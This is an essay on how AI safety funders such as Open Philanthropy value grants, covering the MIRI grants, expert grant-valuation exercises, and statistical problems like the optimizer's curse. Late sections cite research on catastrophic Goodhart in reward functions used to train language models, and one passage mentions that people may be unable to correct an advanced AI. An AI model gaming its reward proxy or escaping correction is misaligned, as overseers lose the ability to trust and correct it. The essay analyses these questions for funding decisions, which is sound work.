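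Davis's request for specific criticisms is fair, and some of the inputs are easy to criticise. He had based the 40% cut for AI on informal conversations with several people, some at AI laboratories, and on his own judgement. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with a proper survey. The later version of the model lets users set a different multiplier for each fund, and it separates the possibility that effects fade from the possibility that nobody knows whether they are good. Davis and Duffy had suggested similar changes in reply to readers, which is some evidence against the charge that the organisation ignores criticism.

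Readers who dispute some of the choices still need to know how much those choices affect the allocation. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes to the value of invertebrates can substantially alter the share for animals, and that assumptions about the far future can do the same to the share for catastrophic risks. Duffy promised a detailed sensitivity analysis when the fund launched, but the fund's website still describes it as in preparation.

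## How Open Philanthropy chose AI safety grants without such models

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund has distributed about $700,000 with the help of a model. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, has committed over a thousand times as much since 2024 and has relied mostly on the judgement of its staff and advisers. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* links the change to its growing work with other donors.

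### The first grant to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI's research was good and whether it would matter, but did not publish a calculation of lives saved or risk reduced.

MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered especially noteworthy. It favoured work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because a large grant would pay for new hires. All five results concerned the mathematics of reliable reasoning, and four dealt with how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer,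 separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research agenda might make advanced AI safer.

With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together resembled what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement looks sound so far, since today's leading systems use deep learning.

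MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for a long discussion. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work. For example, if reviewers had a 90% chance of being unimpressed by weak work and a 70% chance by strong work, someone who gave MIRI's work an even chance of being strong should lower that only to 44%.

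Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 largely to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. It saw several reasons to give. Its reviewers might be wrong, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI was also unlikely to get much money from traditional sources, and it had described the problem of giving AI the right values in detail as early as 2001. But staff worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

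Several of these reasons correspond to factors in the usual chain. For example, the lack of other funders is relevant to counterfactual impact, and the reviews are relevant to how much risk the research could remove. The probability of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake cancel out when comparing AI safety groups, so Open Philanthropy didn't need to estimate them. Karnofsky, who had argued in 2011 against acting on expected values built from rough guesses, was one of the three people behind the decision.

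### Another hundred hours on the agenda

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the main part of MIRI's agenda, which aims at a complete theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but no version persuaded them or seemed to capture what MIRI believed. He instead gave a simple argument that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is capable enough, that designers who lack a satisfying theory of reasoning will make many mistakes, and that even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

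Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping to make AI safe, assuming little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other approaches, such as training AI to reason in ways that people approve of.

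Part of his doubt came from the theory's lack of supporters among AI researchers. He acknowledged a counterexample in MIRI's work on how agents should make decisions, which he thought was good even though it had few supporters among philosophers. He would not go as low as 1%, because people he respected at MIRI disagreed with him. One reader worried that the rival approach looked better only because fewer people had searched it for flaws.

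Suppose that $50 million gave MIRI a 10% chance of completing its theory, and that the completed theory would cut a 3% risk of extinction by a tenth. A cost-effectiveness model would multiply these numbers to get a reduction in risk of 3 in 10,000, equivalent to saving 2.4 million of the people now alive at about $20 each. Even with a sceptic's estimate of the theory's usefulness, MIRI would look far more cost-effective than malaria nets. But Open Philanthropy had already decided to fund AI safety and wanted to know whether other research in the field was better than MIRI's.

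Dewey thought it was, mainly because other research would draw more people into the field. He still wanted someone to pursue MIRI's theory in case he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for that. He was ambivalent about paying it to grow.

### Larger grants on much the same case

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support a few months later, and by 2020 it had recommended about $14.6 million for MIRI in total.

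| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main basis for the decision or its size |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for a year | Reviews of five results, and a wish to signal limited support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee's investigation |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | The committee's combined judgements |

A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety wrote the 2017 review. It praised "logical induction", the only one of the original five results that no outside reviewer had seen. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep that result confidential. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

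One enthusiast among many reviewers is limited evidence. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of being very impressed by work of little value, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of 13 reviewers would be. But the new reviewer was better qualified than most, and one well-informed enthusiast is stronger evidence that the work has some chance of being great than that it is probably good.

The 2019 grant came from an investigation by the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, and Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* repeats this and attributes the final figure to the committee's "aggregated judgments". Readers therefore can't tell why the grant became so much larger. The committee's members must have had some view of what more money for MIRI would achieve, but no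 outsider could check it.

### How the same funder values a tuberculosis trial

Open Philanthropy's global health staff do calculate cost-effectiveness. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a target of slightly over 2,000 units of benefit per dollar, where one unit is the benefit of giving $1 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. Preventing the loss of one year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units.

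One calculation concerns a grant to test whether statins, cheap drugs that lower cholesterol, also help tuberculosis patients:

- 5.5 million people could benefit, and 60% of them would take the drug.
- The drug would lower their chance of dying from 6% to 5.4%, which prevents about 19,900 deaths a year.
- Each death costs 27 years of healthy life, so a year's use is worth about 54 billion units.
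- The grant would bring the drug into use one year sooner.
- The trials have a 40% chance of success, and the whole programme costs $7 million.

The result is about 3,000 units per dollar. More than a year later, staff thought they should have assumed a 30% chance of success, a time gain of three years, and widespread use ten years later than they had. They reported that these changes would raise the result overall. With them, the result rises to about 5,700 if tuberculosis cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the calculation assumes.

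The estimate for a second example, a cheap test for lead in paint, is 6,500 units per dollar. The staff found that it stayed above 2,000 when they moved any one input to the pessimistic end of its range. But it falls to about 1,600 if half as many countries adopt the test and its developers deserve half as much of the credit.

These calculations also contain guesses, and staff weigh them alongside a group's leadership, its record and benefits that are hard to quantify. But the trials will show whether statins save lives, and health ministries already count tuberculosis deaths, while nobody will get a comparable result for a theory of reasoning.

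Open Philanthropy produced at least one figure for existential risk. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated that faster responses to new pathogens would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduced. She meant this as a conservative bound, and thought work on AI did more per dollar. Counting only people now alive, the estimate is equivalent to $25,000 per life saved, which is more than malaria nets cost. A table in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* compares Open Philanthropy's figure with an anonymous funding bar of $1 billion for the same reduction, or $1,250 per life.

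The Oxford project's unadjusted estimate implies that MIRI could save the world for about $490 billion, roughly 1/400 of Cotra's bound. A funder who believed both figures would have had little reason to limit MIRI's grant to $500,000. Open Philanthropy must have implicitly judged MIRI far less cost-effective than the Oxford estimate implies, or other AI research far more cost-effective than Cotra's bound implies.

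### Six researchers value the grants of 2018

In 2022 Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute tried to make such implicit ratings explicit. He asked six researchers to estimate how much good each of the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 had done compared with the others, counting only what would not have happened without the grant. He chose people whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. They were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one who stayed anonymous.

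Participants used two methods to value the grants before discussing them. In the first, they looked at pairs of grants in a program and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. The program then calculated a value for each grant from their answers, which could be inconsistent. In the second, they compared each grant with one grant in a group of similar ones, and then compared the groups with a year of Christiano's work. One participant estimated that a year of his work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. After seeing the results of both methods, each participant gave a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and estimated their values again.

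In many cases, one person's two estimates for the same grant had 90% intervals that did not overlap. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, both would contain it at least 80% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs would fail to overlap. Sempere thought the intervals were generally too narrow, although some people may have given intervals for a grant's average value instead of the full range of its possible effects.

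The estimates were heavy-tailed, like those the models produce. Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant and almost none to several others, and they disagreed about whether grants could do harm. Before the discussion, one participant attributed 71% of the total value to a grant for GovAI, an AI governance research group, over three times as much as to the next most valuable grant.

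Afterwards Sempere found the group mostly in agreement. On a scale where the nine grants add up to about 100, the six 90% intervals for GovAI were −16 to 54, 0.1 to 1,000, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124, and 48 to 90. All six overlap between 48 and 54, but the widest would overlap with almost any other interval, and the lowest includes negative values, which would mean the grant did harm.

The discussion may have spread knowledge, or it may have pressured people to conform. Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggested comparing the results with those of a separate group. He had also given everyone a briefing that contained some of his own opinions. One participant thought the later agreement came from people using common sense to move points between grants, not from the elaborate comparisons. A reader found that someone whose own median was 35 had made an entry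 of 250 to 320.

The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or up to five hours a grant. Sempere calculated that at that rate, valuing a year's grants across the effective altruism community would take the equivalent of half to two full-time jobs. The time required is therefore a poor excuse for having no estimates, but it's unclear how much anyone should trust estimates that change with the method.

A larger survey had a similar difficulty. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Scott Alexander (2024) asked blog readers who had experience in AI safety to value various goods relative to one additional safety researcher. The median value of a researcher across fifty usable answers was $125,000, but the answers varied widely. The survey also implied that a 5-point improvement in American AI policy was worth about $8.1 million to a good grantmaker. One reader thought this was far too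 low because the American government has power over all the leading laboratories. Another said that any clarification of "5 points" would wildly change the answer.

### A chain of guesses for GovAI

For important decisions, Sempere preferred to model how a project would have its effect. He gave a quick example for GovAI:

- a 12% chance that someone builds AI with broadly human abilities before 2030
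- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens
- a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, if it happens in Britain
- a rise from 50% to 55%, thanks to GovAI, in the chance that it goes well

The 5-point rise was the key guess. Sempere based it mostly on Allan Dafoe of GovAI having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%, a range that alone changes the result more than tenfold. Another reader objected that the model left out what GovAI probably considered its main contribution, bringing people into the field.

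Sempere reported that GovAI reduces existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. His inputs give 0.162, so he seems to have also multiplied by the original 50%. He then replaced each number with a distribution and reported 0.52 points. Recalculating the average from his distributions gives 0.052, so he probably misplaced a decimal point.

The slips don't affect his conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. He valued each 0.01 points at $100 million to $1 billion, so even 0.052 points would be worth at least $520 million, far more than GovAI's budget. But if a tenfold error doesn't change the conclusion, the method is little help in choosing among several groups that all look outstanding.

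The example also illustrates the best argument for writing such models, which is that readers can check them. Anyone who judges GovAI worth funding without a calculation must still guess whether powerful AI is near, who will build it and whether GovAI can influence them. Leaving these guesses unwritten doesn't make them more accurate. Because Sempere published his, readers can find the two slips and dispute the 5 points, which they can't do with the committee's judgement of MIRI.

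### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve, such as how much a $10 million donation would reduce extinction risk. He thought even rough figures would help donors.

Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such figures with anything like GiveWell's rigour, because an analyst would have to make up uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically alter the results. He still thought people in AI safety should quantify their beliefs more, and as an example he linked to his own rough model of a test for how AI systems treat animals. About two hours later, someone familiar with the project told him that the test had cost around a tenth of what he had assumed.

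Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously been at GiveWell, argued that estimates in a fast-moving field soon go out of date. A line of research can become popular and fall out of favour within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, relies on studies that can take eight years. She added that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, and that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities means taking positions on hard philosophical questions, such as how to value future people.

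Her first point is a good reason not to spend years on a single estimate, but a weaker reason to avoid rough estimates, because a grantmaker's private opinion of a group goes out of date just as quickly. A grantmaker who has written down the inputs at least knows which one to change after an election.

Incentives may discourage cost-effectiveness estimates as much as the difficulty of making them does. Austin Chen of Manifund, an online platform for grants, pointed out that AI safety is a small field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin. Large funders gain little by publishing their analyses, since they get their money anyway and would open themselves to criticism. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give over $100,000 a year to AI safety, said that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

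Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a single ranking was doomed to fail. He suggested grouping donors' basic assumptions into worldviews and estimating what an extra million dollars would do under each. The Cross-Cause Fund later did something similar for whole causes. When a reader asked in April 2026 what Manifund had published since the debate, Chen named one analysis, which covered people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

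### How funders decide in 2026

Coefficient Giving has grown too fast to give every group the kind of review it gave MIRI. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and developing the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. The largest grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is eleven times the total of MIRI's four grants above.

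The organisation has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. It argues that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that groups need time to expand, so money is worth more now than later. If that is right, a slow investigation makes a grant less valuable. The organisation says it prioritises impact over the amount it gives away and will keep rejecting good proposals, but it has published no measure of impact for these grants comparable to the 2,000 units per dollar in global health.

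Open Philanthropy does compare returns in some way. Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Singularity Institute, now manages a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that some groups could use more money well, but not well enough to meet "our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment). He expects a new hire to direct over $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 for each working hour, whereas the Oxford volunteers had spent an hour on every £12.50.

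In the comments, Alexander named five groups that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why money was sitting idle for lack of investigators. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires people for a month or two to assess groups with what he called common-sense models. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the other fund may be doing harm if it doesn't. Muehlhauser replied that some of the five groups might be waiting in a queue or looking for other donors, and that his team spent much of its time creating new organisations.

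The Survival and Flourishing Fund does use numbers in its "S-process". Each assessor states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and a program combines the answers into proposed grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the fund's giving at about $35 million in 2025 and says a new funder, Lightcone Commons, has adopted the same process. The values are still personal judgements, but they allow for diminishing returns, and the assessors have to make them comparable.

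Estimates for individual applicants would also miss much of what Coefficient Giving's staff do. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants there, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by suggesting projects to researchers. He argues that deciding on borderline proposals is not the main part of the job. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, Aaron Scher accepted that seeking better proposals could be valuable but wanted much more evidence that it works. He thought that without an explicit account of how grantmakers, money and applicants combine to produce impact, people should doubt any funder who claims to need more grantmakers.

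### Looking back at past grants

Most of the published evidence is about successes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project with five fellows, which became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. That is a large observable result for a small grant, although some of the fellows would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, said many of the organisation's most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe.

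Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites a $143,000 grant that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove its programme's value, because large successes are meant to make up for many failures. But donors would also need to know what the whole programme cost and how much good the successes did. The evidence of success here is a grant from another funder, which also had to guess what the research would achieve.

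In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving writes that her team's surveys and conversations suggest earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. This helps in judging whether such programmes bring people into the field. It is less informative about programmes whose participants left, and it doesn't show how much the work of those who stayed reduces the risk.

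A list of successes also leaves out grants that may have done harm. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, about twice what it gave MIRI in four grants. The grant was part of a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong. Judging the grant fairly requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without the money and without Karnofsky on its board, which is as hard to establish as the effect of MIRI's papers.

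Sempere's experiment avoided this selection by starting from every sizeable AI safety grant from a single year, including those that seemed worthless. The AI grants of 2025 would be a harder test, since Coefficient Giving alone made 226 of them, according to the bulletin. Valuing each grant could take up to five hours, so valuing them all could take about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

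## Whether a very high estimate is evidence of very high value

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million without publishing an estimate of the lives this would save. The Oxford volunteers gave MIRI nothing, although they had used an unadjusted model to estimate its value at two billion HEWALYs per $10,000. The other models' estimates are also only loosely related to where the money went.

| Model | Unit | Input that matters most | Correction | Who built it | What happened to the money |
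|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | Lives per dollar | Chance that current work makes the difference | None | A researcher at the institute it favoured | A supporter cited it in a fundraiser |
| Dickens, 2016 | Multiples of GiveDirectly | Median and width of the prior | Lognormal prior | A donor choosing a charity | The model favoured the Good Food Institute |
| Oxford project, 2017 | HEWALYs per $10,000 | Width of the prior | Lognormal prior | Volunteers with £10,000 to give | All of it went to 80,000 Hours |
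| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2022 | Share of humanity's potential per dollar | Long-term loss from a nuclear war | A small deduction for moral hazard | Four authors, three with ties to ALLFED | ALLFED cited an earlier version in an appeal |
| CAIS, 2023 | QARYs per $1 million | Relevance of the research topic | Discounts for delay and for people leaving AI | Modellers working for CAIS, which ran several of the programmes | CAIS went on holding socials |
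| Rethink Priorities, 2023 to 2026 | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Length and size of the future | Bargaining between worldviews | An organisation with grants from most of the recommended funds' managers | Over $700,000, split between three causes |

We know of no case in which a funder moved a large sum because an unadjusted estimate was very high. The two models with a formal prior both ranked something else above AI safety research. In every row, nobody has measured the input that matters most, and in several rows the model's builders had a stake in the result.

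The highest estimates would tend to be too high even if every model builder were disinterested. People model the charities that already look exceptional, and then pay attention to the highest result. This selects for real merit, but also for mistakes in the charity's favour.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

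Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. A reader noticed an error in their simulation, and they published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

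For research groups the errors are much larger. Take ten groups that are in fact equally good, and suppose that an analyst estimates each of them with a lognormal error whose log standard deviation is 3.13, the figure for charity A's five uncertain factors. A typical estimate is then off by a factor of about 23, and it is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that all ten errors fall below *z* standard deviations is Φ(*z*)¹⁰, which equals one half when *z* is 1.50. The highest estimate is therefore typically

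$$e^{3.13 \times 1.50} \approx 109$$

times the true value. The lowest is typically too low by the same factor, so the analyst would report that the best group is more than 10,000 times as good as the worst, when there is no difference between them.

The figure of 109 assumes that the *median* error is a factor of 1, which is roughly true when someone multiplies five best guesses. If the *mean* error is a factor of 1 instead, which is the usual definition of unbiased, most estimates are far too low. The highest of the ten is then typically about 0.8 times the true value, but it averages about nine times the true value because it is occasionally extremely high.

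Reporting a simulation's mean can make the overestimate larger. If the analyst's wide intervals describe her own possible errors, and she averages over them, each estimate is multiplied by 134, the ratio of charity A's mean to its median. The highest of ten estimates is then typically about 14,600 times the true value.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to consider the options together and estimate how much of the spread in the estimates comes from real differences in value. The variances of true values and independent errors add, so the ranking is informative only if the estimates are spread more widely than errors alone would make them. In the example they aren't, so all ten estimates should be pulled to the same number. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author published much the same analysis, also with a hierarchical Bayesian model, a year after Smith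 and Winkler. The method needs a set of comparable options and some idea of the size of the errors, and a donor looking at a single model of a single organisation has neither.

### Lewis's geometry

Gregory Lewis explains geometrically why the option with the highest estimate is seldom the best. If we plot many projects with their estimates on the horizontal axis and their true values on the vertical axis, the points form a tilted ellipse. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) trace this picture to a diagram of family heights that Francis Galton drew in 1886. Because an ellipse has no corner, its rightmost point, the highest estimate, lies below its topmost point, the highest true value.

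*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) uses intelligence and wealth to explain why the people or things that score highest on one measure are often not the highest on a related one. For every ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. Some of the 500 are likely to be exceptionally hard-working too, and they end up richer than the cleverest ten. Similarly, there are many more good projects than superb ones, and some of the good ones will by chance get estimates that are too high.

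Lewis's second picture represents the estimates and the true values as two arrows. The angle between them is small if the estimates track the true values and a right angle if the two are unrelated. The expected true value is the estimate's distance along the first arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Because the cosine is never more than 1, the expected value is never further from the average than the estimate is, and the gap between them grows in proportion to the estimate.

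He equates this cosine with R², the share of the variance that the estimates explain, but it is the correlation *r*, the square root of R². For charities, this mistake doesn't change the multiplier. Multiplying by *r* is right if we measure estimates and true values each in their own standard deviations. But if an estimate is the truth plus an independent error, the estimates are more spread out than the true values, and converting between the two scales introduces a second factor of *r*. The multiplier is then R², the same as the weight *w* in Dickens's shrinkage formula.

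Lewis had already applied the idea to charities, under the pseudonym Thrasymachus. In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (Thrasymachus, 2014), he takes an old GiveWell estimate that malaria nets buy a year of healthy life for $45. That is 2,222 years per $100,000, which has a base-ten logarithm of 3.35. He assumes an R² of 0.9 for GiveWell's estimate, which lowers the logarithm to 3.01 and raises the cost to $97 per year of healthy life, so even an excellent estimate is out by a factor of about two. For a charity that wants to build a friendly AI, he suggests an R² of perhaps 0.1. At that R², the charity's estimate would have to exceed 10²⁵ years of healthy life per dollar before a donor should prefer it to nets.

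That threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Shrinking a logarithm towards zero means shrinking the estimate towards one, here one year of healthy life per $100,000. If Lewis had used years per $1,000, the same method would have given a threshold of about 10⁹ years per dollar. He offered the AI example as an illustration, and he listed not knowing the average charity's value among the method's obstacles. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, or a few hundred years of life, fails the test at either threshold. But a donor can't put much faith in a test whose threshold changes by sixteen orders of magnitude with the unit.

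Lewis concluded that the top-ranked charity is probably not the best one but is still the donor's best bet, because the donor doesn't know which of the others is better. He therefore criticised Karnofsky's 2011 model, in which a higher estimate can imply a lower value.

### When the estimates are not equally reliable

Lewis's rule holds among estimates of equal quality. In *How much do you believe your results*, Neyman (2023) imagines 2,000 trials of health interventions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials (the good ones) and 3 in the other half (the noisy ones). Nearly all of the highest scores come from noisy trials. To correct for the error, scores from good trials should be multiplied by 0.5 and scores from noisy trials by 0.1, so a score of 10 from a noisy trial implies a quality of 1, while a score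 of 4 from a good trial implies 2. After this correction, the top ten almost certainly all come from good trials. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation, the intervention with the highest corrected score is still very likely to come from a good trial.

In Neyman's last variant, nobody knows how noisy any particular trial is. The size of its error has a lognormal distribution, mostly between 1 and 3, so a very high score is evidence that the trial was noisy. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a score of 2.8, and declines for all higher scores. Karnofsky had obtained the same decline by assuming that the error equals the estimate, which Lewis found implausible. Neyman needs only the weaker assumption that we are unsure how large the error is.

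A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raised this worry about comparisons between causes, citing a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on how extreme performance can be a sign of unreliability. For example, the commenter said, we are much less sure of the value of AI safety research than of the short-term benefits of cash transfers. A donor who compares the two raw estimates ignores this difference in reliability.

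### Heavy-tailed value and heavy-tailed error

A reader objected to Neyman's assumption that the quality of interventions is normally distributed. If the best intervention is ten standard deviations above the mean, an ordinary experimental error will hardly affect our estimate of it.

Internet companies have found something like this in their own data. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) report in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* that the effects of changes to Bing, Facebook and eBay are heavy-tailed: most changes do almost nothing and a few do a lot. The measurement errors are close to normal, because a typical Bing experiment randomly assigns about 20 million users. Under these conditions, a measured improvement of 0.054% implies a real one of about 0.01%, but a measured improvement of 0.081% implies about 0.05%. The expected improvement is five times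 as large even though the measurement is only 1.5 times as large, because a moderately good result is probably luck, while luck rarely produces an outstanding one.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) works out when a high score deserves this kind of trust. It treats a measurement *U* as the true value *V* plus an error *X*, and examines how the expected value of *V* changes as we require higher values of *U*. The paper covers proxies for goals in general, though it was written mainly with AI systems trained to score well on human ratings in mind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to the reward functions used in training language models. A cost-effectiveness estimate is also a proxy, so the same mathematics applies.

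Suppose that a score of 6 is needed. If *V* and *X* are both normal, a value of 3 with an error of 3 is far more likely than a 6 from either one alone, so high scores contain some of each. If both are heavy-tailed, one extreme draw is more likely than two moderately large ones, and a high score is almost all value or almost all error. The heavier tail then decides which it usually is. The proof, in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives

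$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V]$$

under three conditions:

- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential, a slightly stronger requirement than being heavy-tailed, which the lognormal and the Pareto both meet.
- The chance that *V* exceeds *t* shrinks faster than the chance that *X* does, by more than a factor of *t*.

In other words, choosing the highest estimate eventually does no better than choosing at random. If *V* and *X* swap places in the second and third conditions, extreme scores consist almost entirely of value. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, the expected value rises without limit, provided *V* has no upper bound.

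The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the chance of a value above *t* is *t*^(−*a*) and the chance of an error above *t* is *t*^(−*b*), so a smaller *a* or *b* means a heavier tail. A genuine case above *t* is worth *at*/(*a* − 1) on average. The table shows roughly how likely a high estimate is to be genuine, and how much the genuine cases add to its expected value.

| Exponents | Estimate above 100: genuine | Adds | Estimate above 10,000: genuine | Adds |
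|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 3, error 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 1 in a million | 0.015 |
| Value 2, error 1.5 | 1 in 11 | 18 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Value 1.5, error 3 | 999 in 1,000 | 300 | almost certain | 30,000 |

In the second row, the error has the heavier tail, and a higher estimate is more likely to be false. Its expected value still rises, because as estimates increase, the genuine ones become rarer more slowly than their value grows. Choosing higher estimates stops raising expected value only in the first row, where the error's tail is heavier by a wide enough margin.

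Critics attacked the independence assumption. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that a measurement tends to work well in the domain that inspired it and fail elsewhere, so its errors are nothing like random noise. Kwa and Thomas agree that the assumption is strong, and a counterexample published with their post suggests that the good outcomes are fragile. In the counterexample, true values are normally distributed, and the analyst measures exceptional projects perfectly but misjudges ordinary ones. Very high estimates then come almost entirely from ordinary projects, so the expected value of a project with such an estimate falls back to the average. If the errors had been equally large for every project, high estimates would have been useful evidence of high value. Charities may well resemble this example, since those with the best evidence of large effects, such as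 vaccination charities, are also those that analysts can measure well.

If the errors are independent, choosing the highest estimate is on average at least as good as choosing at random from the same set. But it can be worse if the size of the error depends on the true value, even when the estimates are unbiased.

### When errors multiply

Cost-effectiveness models multiply their factors, so a tenfold error in the chance of success produces a tenfold error in the result. The estimate is therefore the true value multiplied by an error. Its logarithm is the logarithm of the true value plus the logarithm of the error, which is the kind of sum Kwa and Thomas analysed. But the tails that matter to their analysis are now those of the logarithms, which are much thinner than the tails of the value and the error themselves.

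| True values | Error factor | Effect of a tenfold higher estimate on expected value, at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Lognormal | Multiplies it by 10^*w*, which is less than ten |
| Lognormal | Power law | Almost none |
| Power law | Lognormal | Multiplies it by ten |

The first row is the shrinkage formula that Dickens and the Oxford project used. Under it, a higher estimate always raises the expected true value, though perhaps very little. If the lognormal value and error were added instead of multiplied, and the error had the wider distribution, very high estimates would eventually stop being evidence of high value.

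In the second row, the expected value approaches a ceiling as the estimate rises. If the true values have a log standard deviation of 1 and the error has an exponent of 1.5, the expected value is about 4.5 times that of the average project, whether the estimate is a million or 10⁴⁰. The third row uses Dickens's Pareto prior.

An estimate made by multiplying positive factors is always positive, so it can't represent research that turns out to be useless or harmful. If that is the danger, the size of the estimate matters less than how often useless projects are given huge estimates, which is what Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed about.

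### How unequal research is

Whether to believe a high estimate depends, then, on how much research groups actually differ and how large the errors are. Most of the data on differences between groups concern citations, which are very unequally distributed. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that the top ten papers from ISCA 2017, a computer architecture conference, were 18% of the papers and had 75% of the citations.

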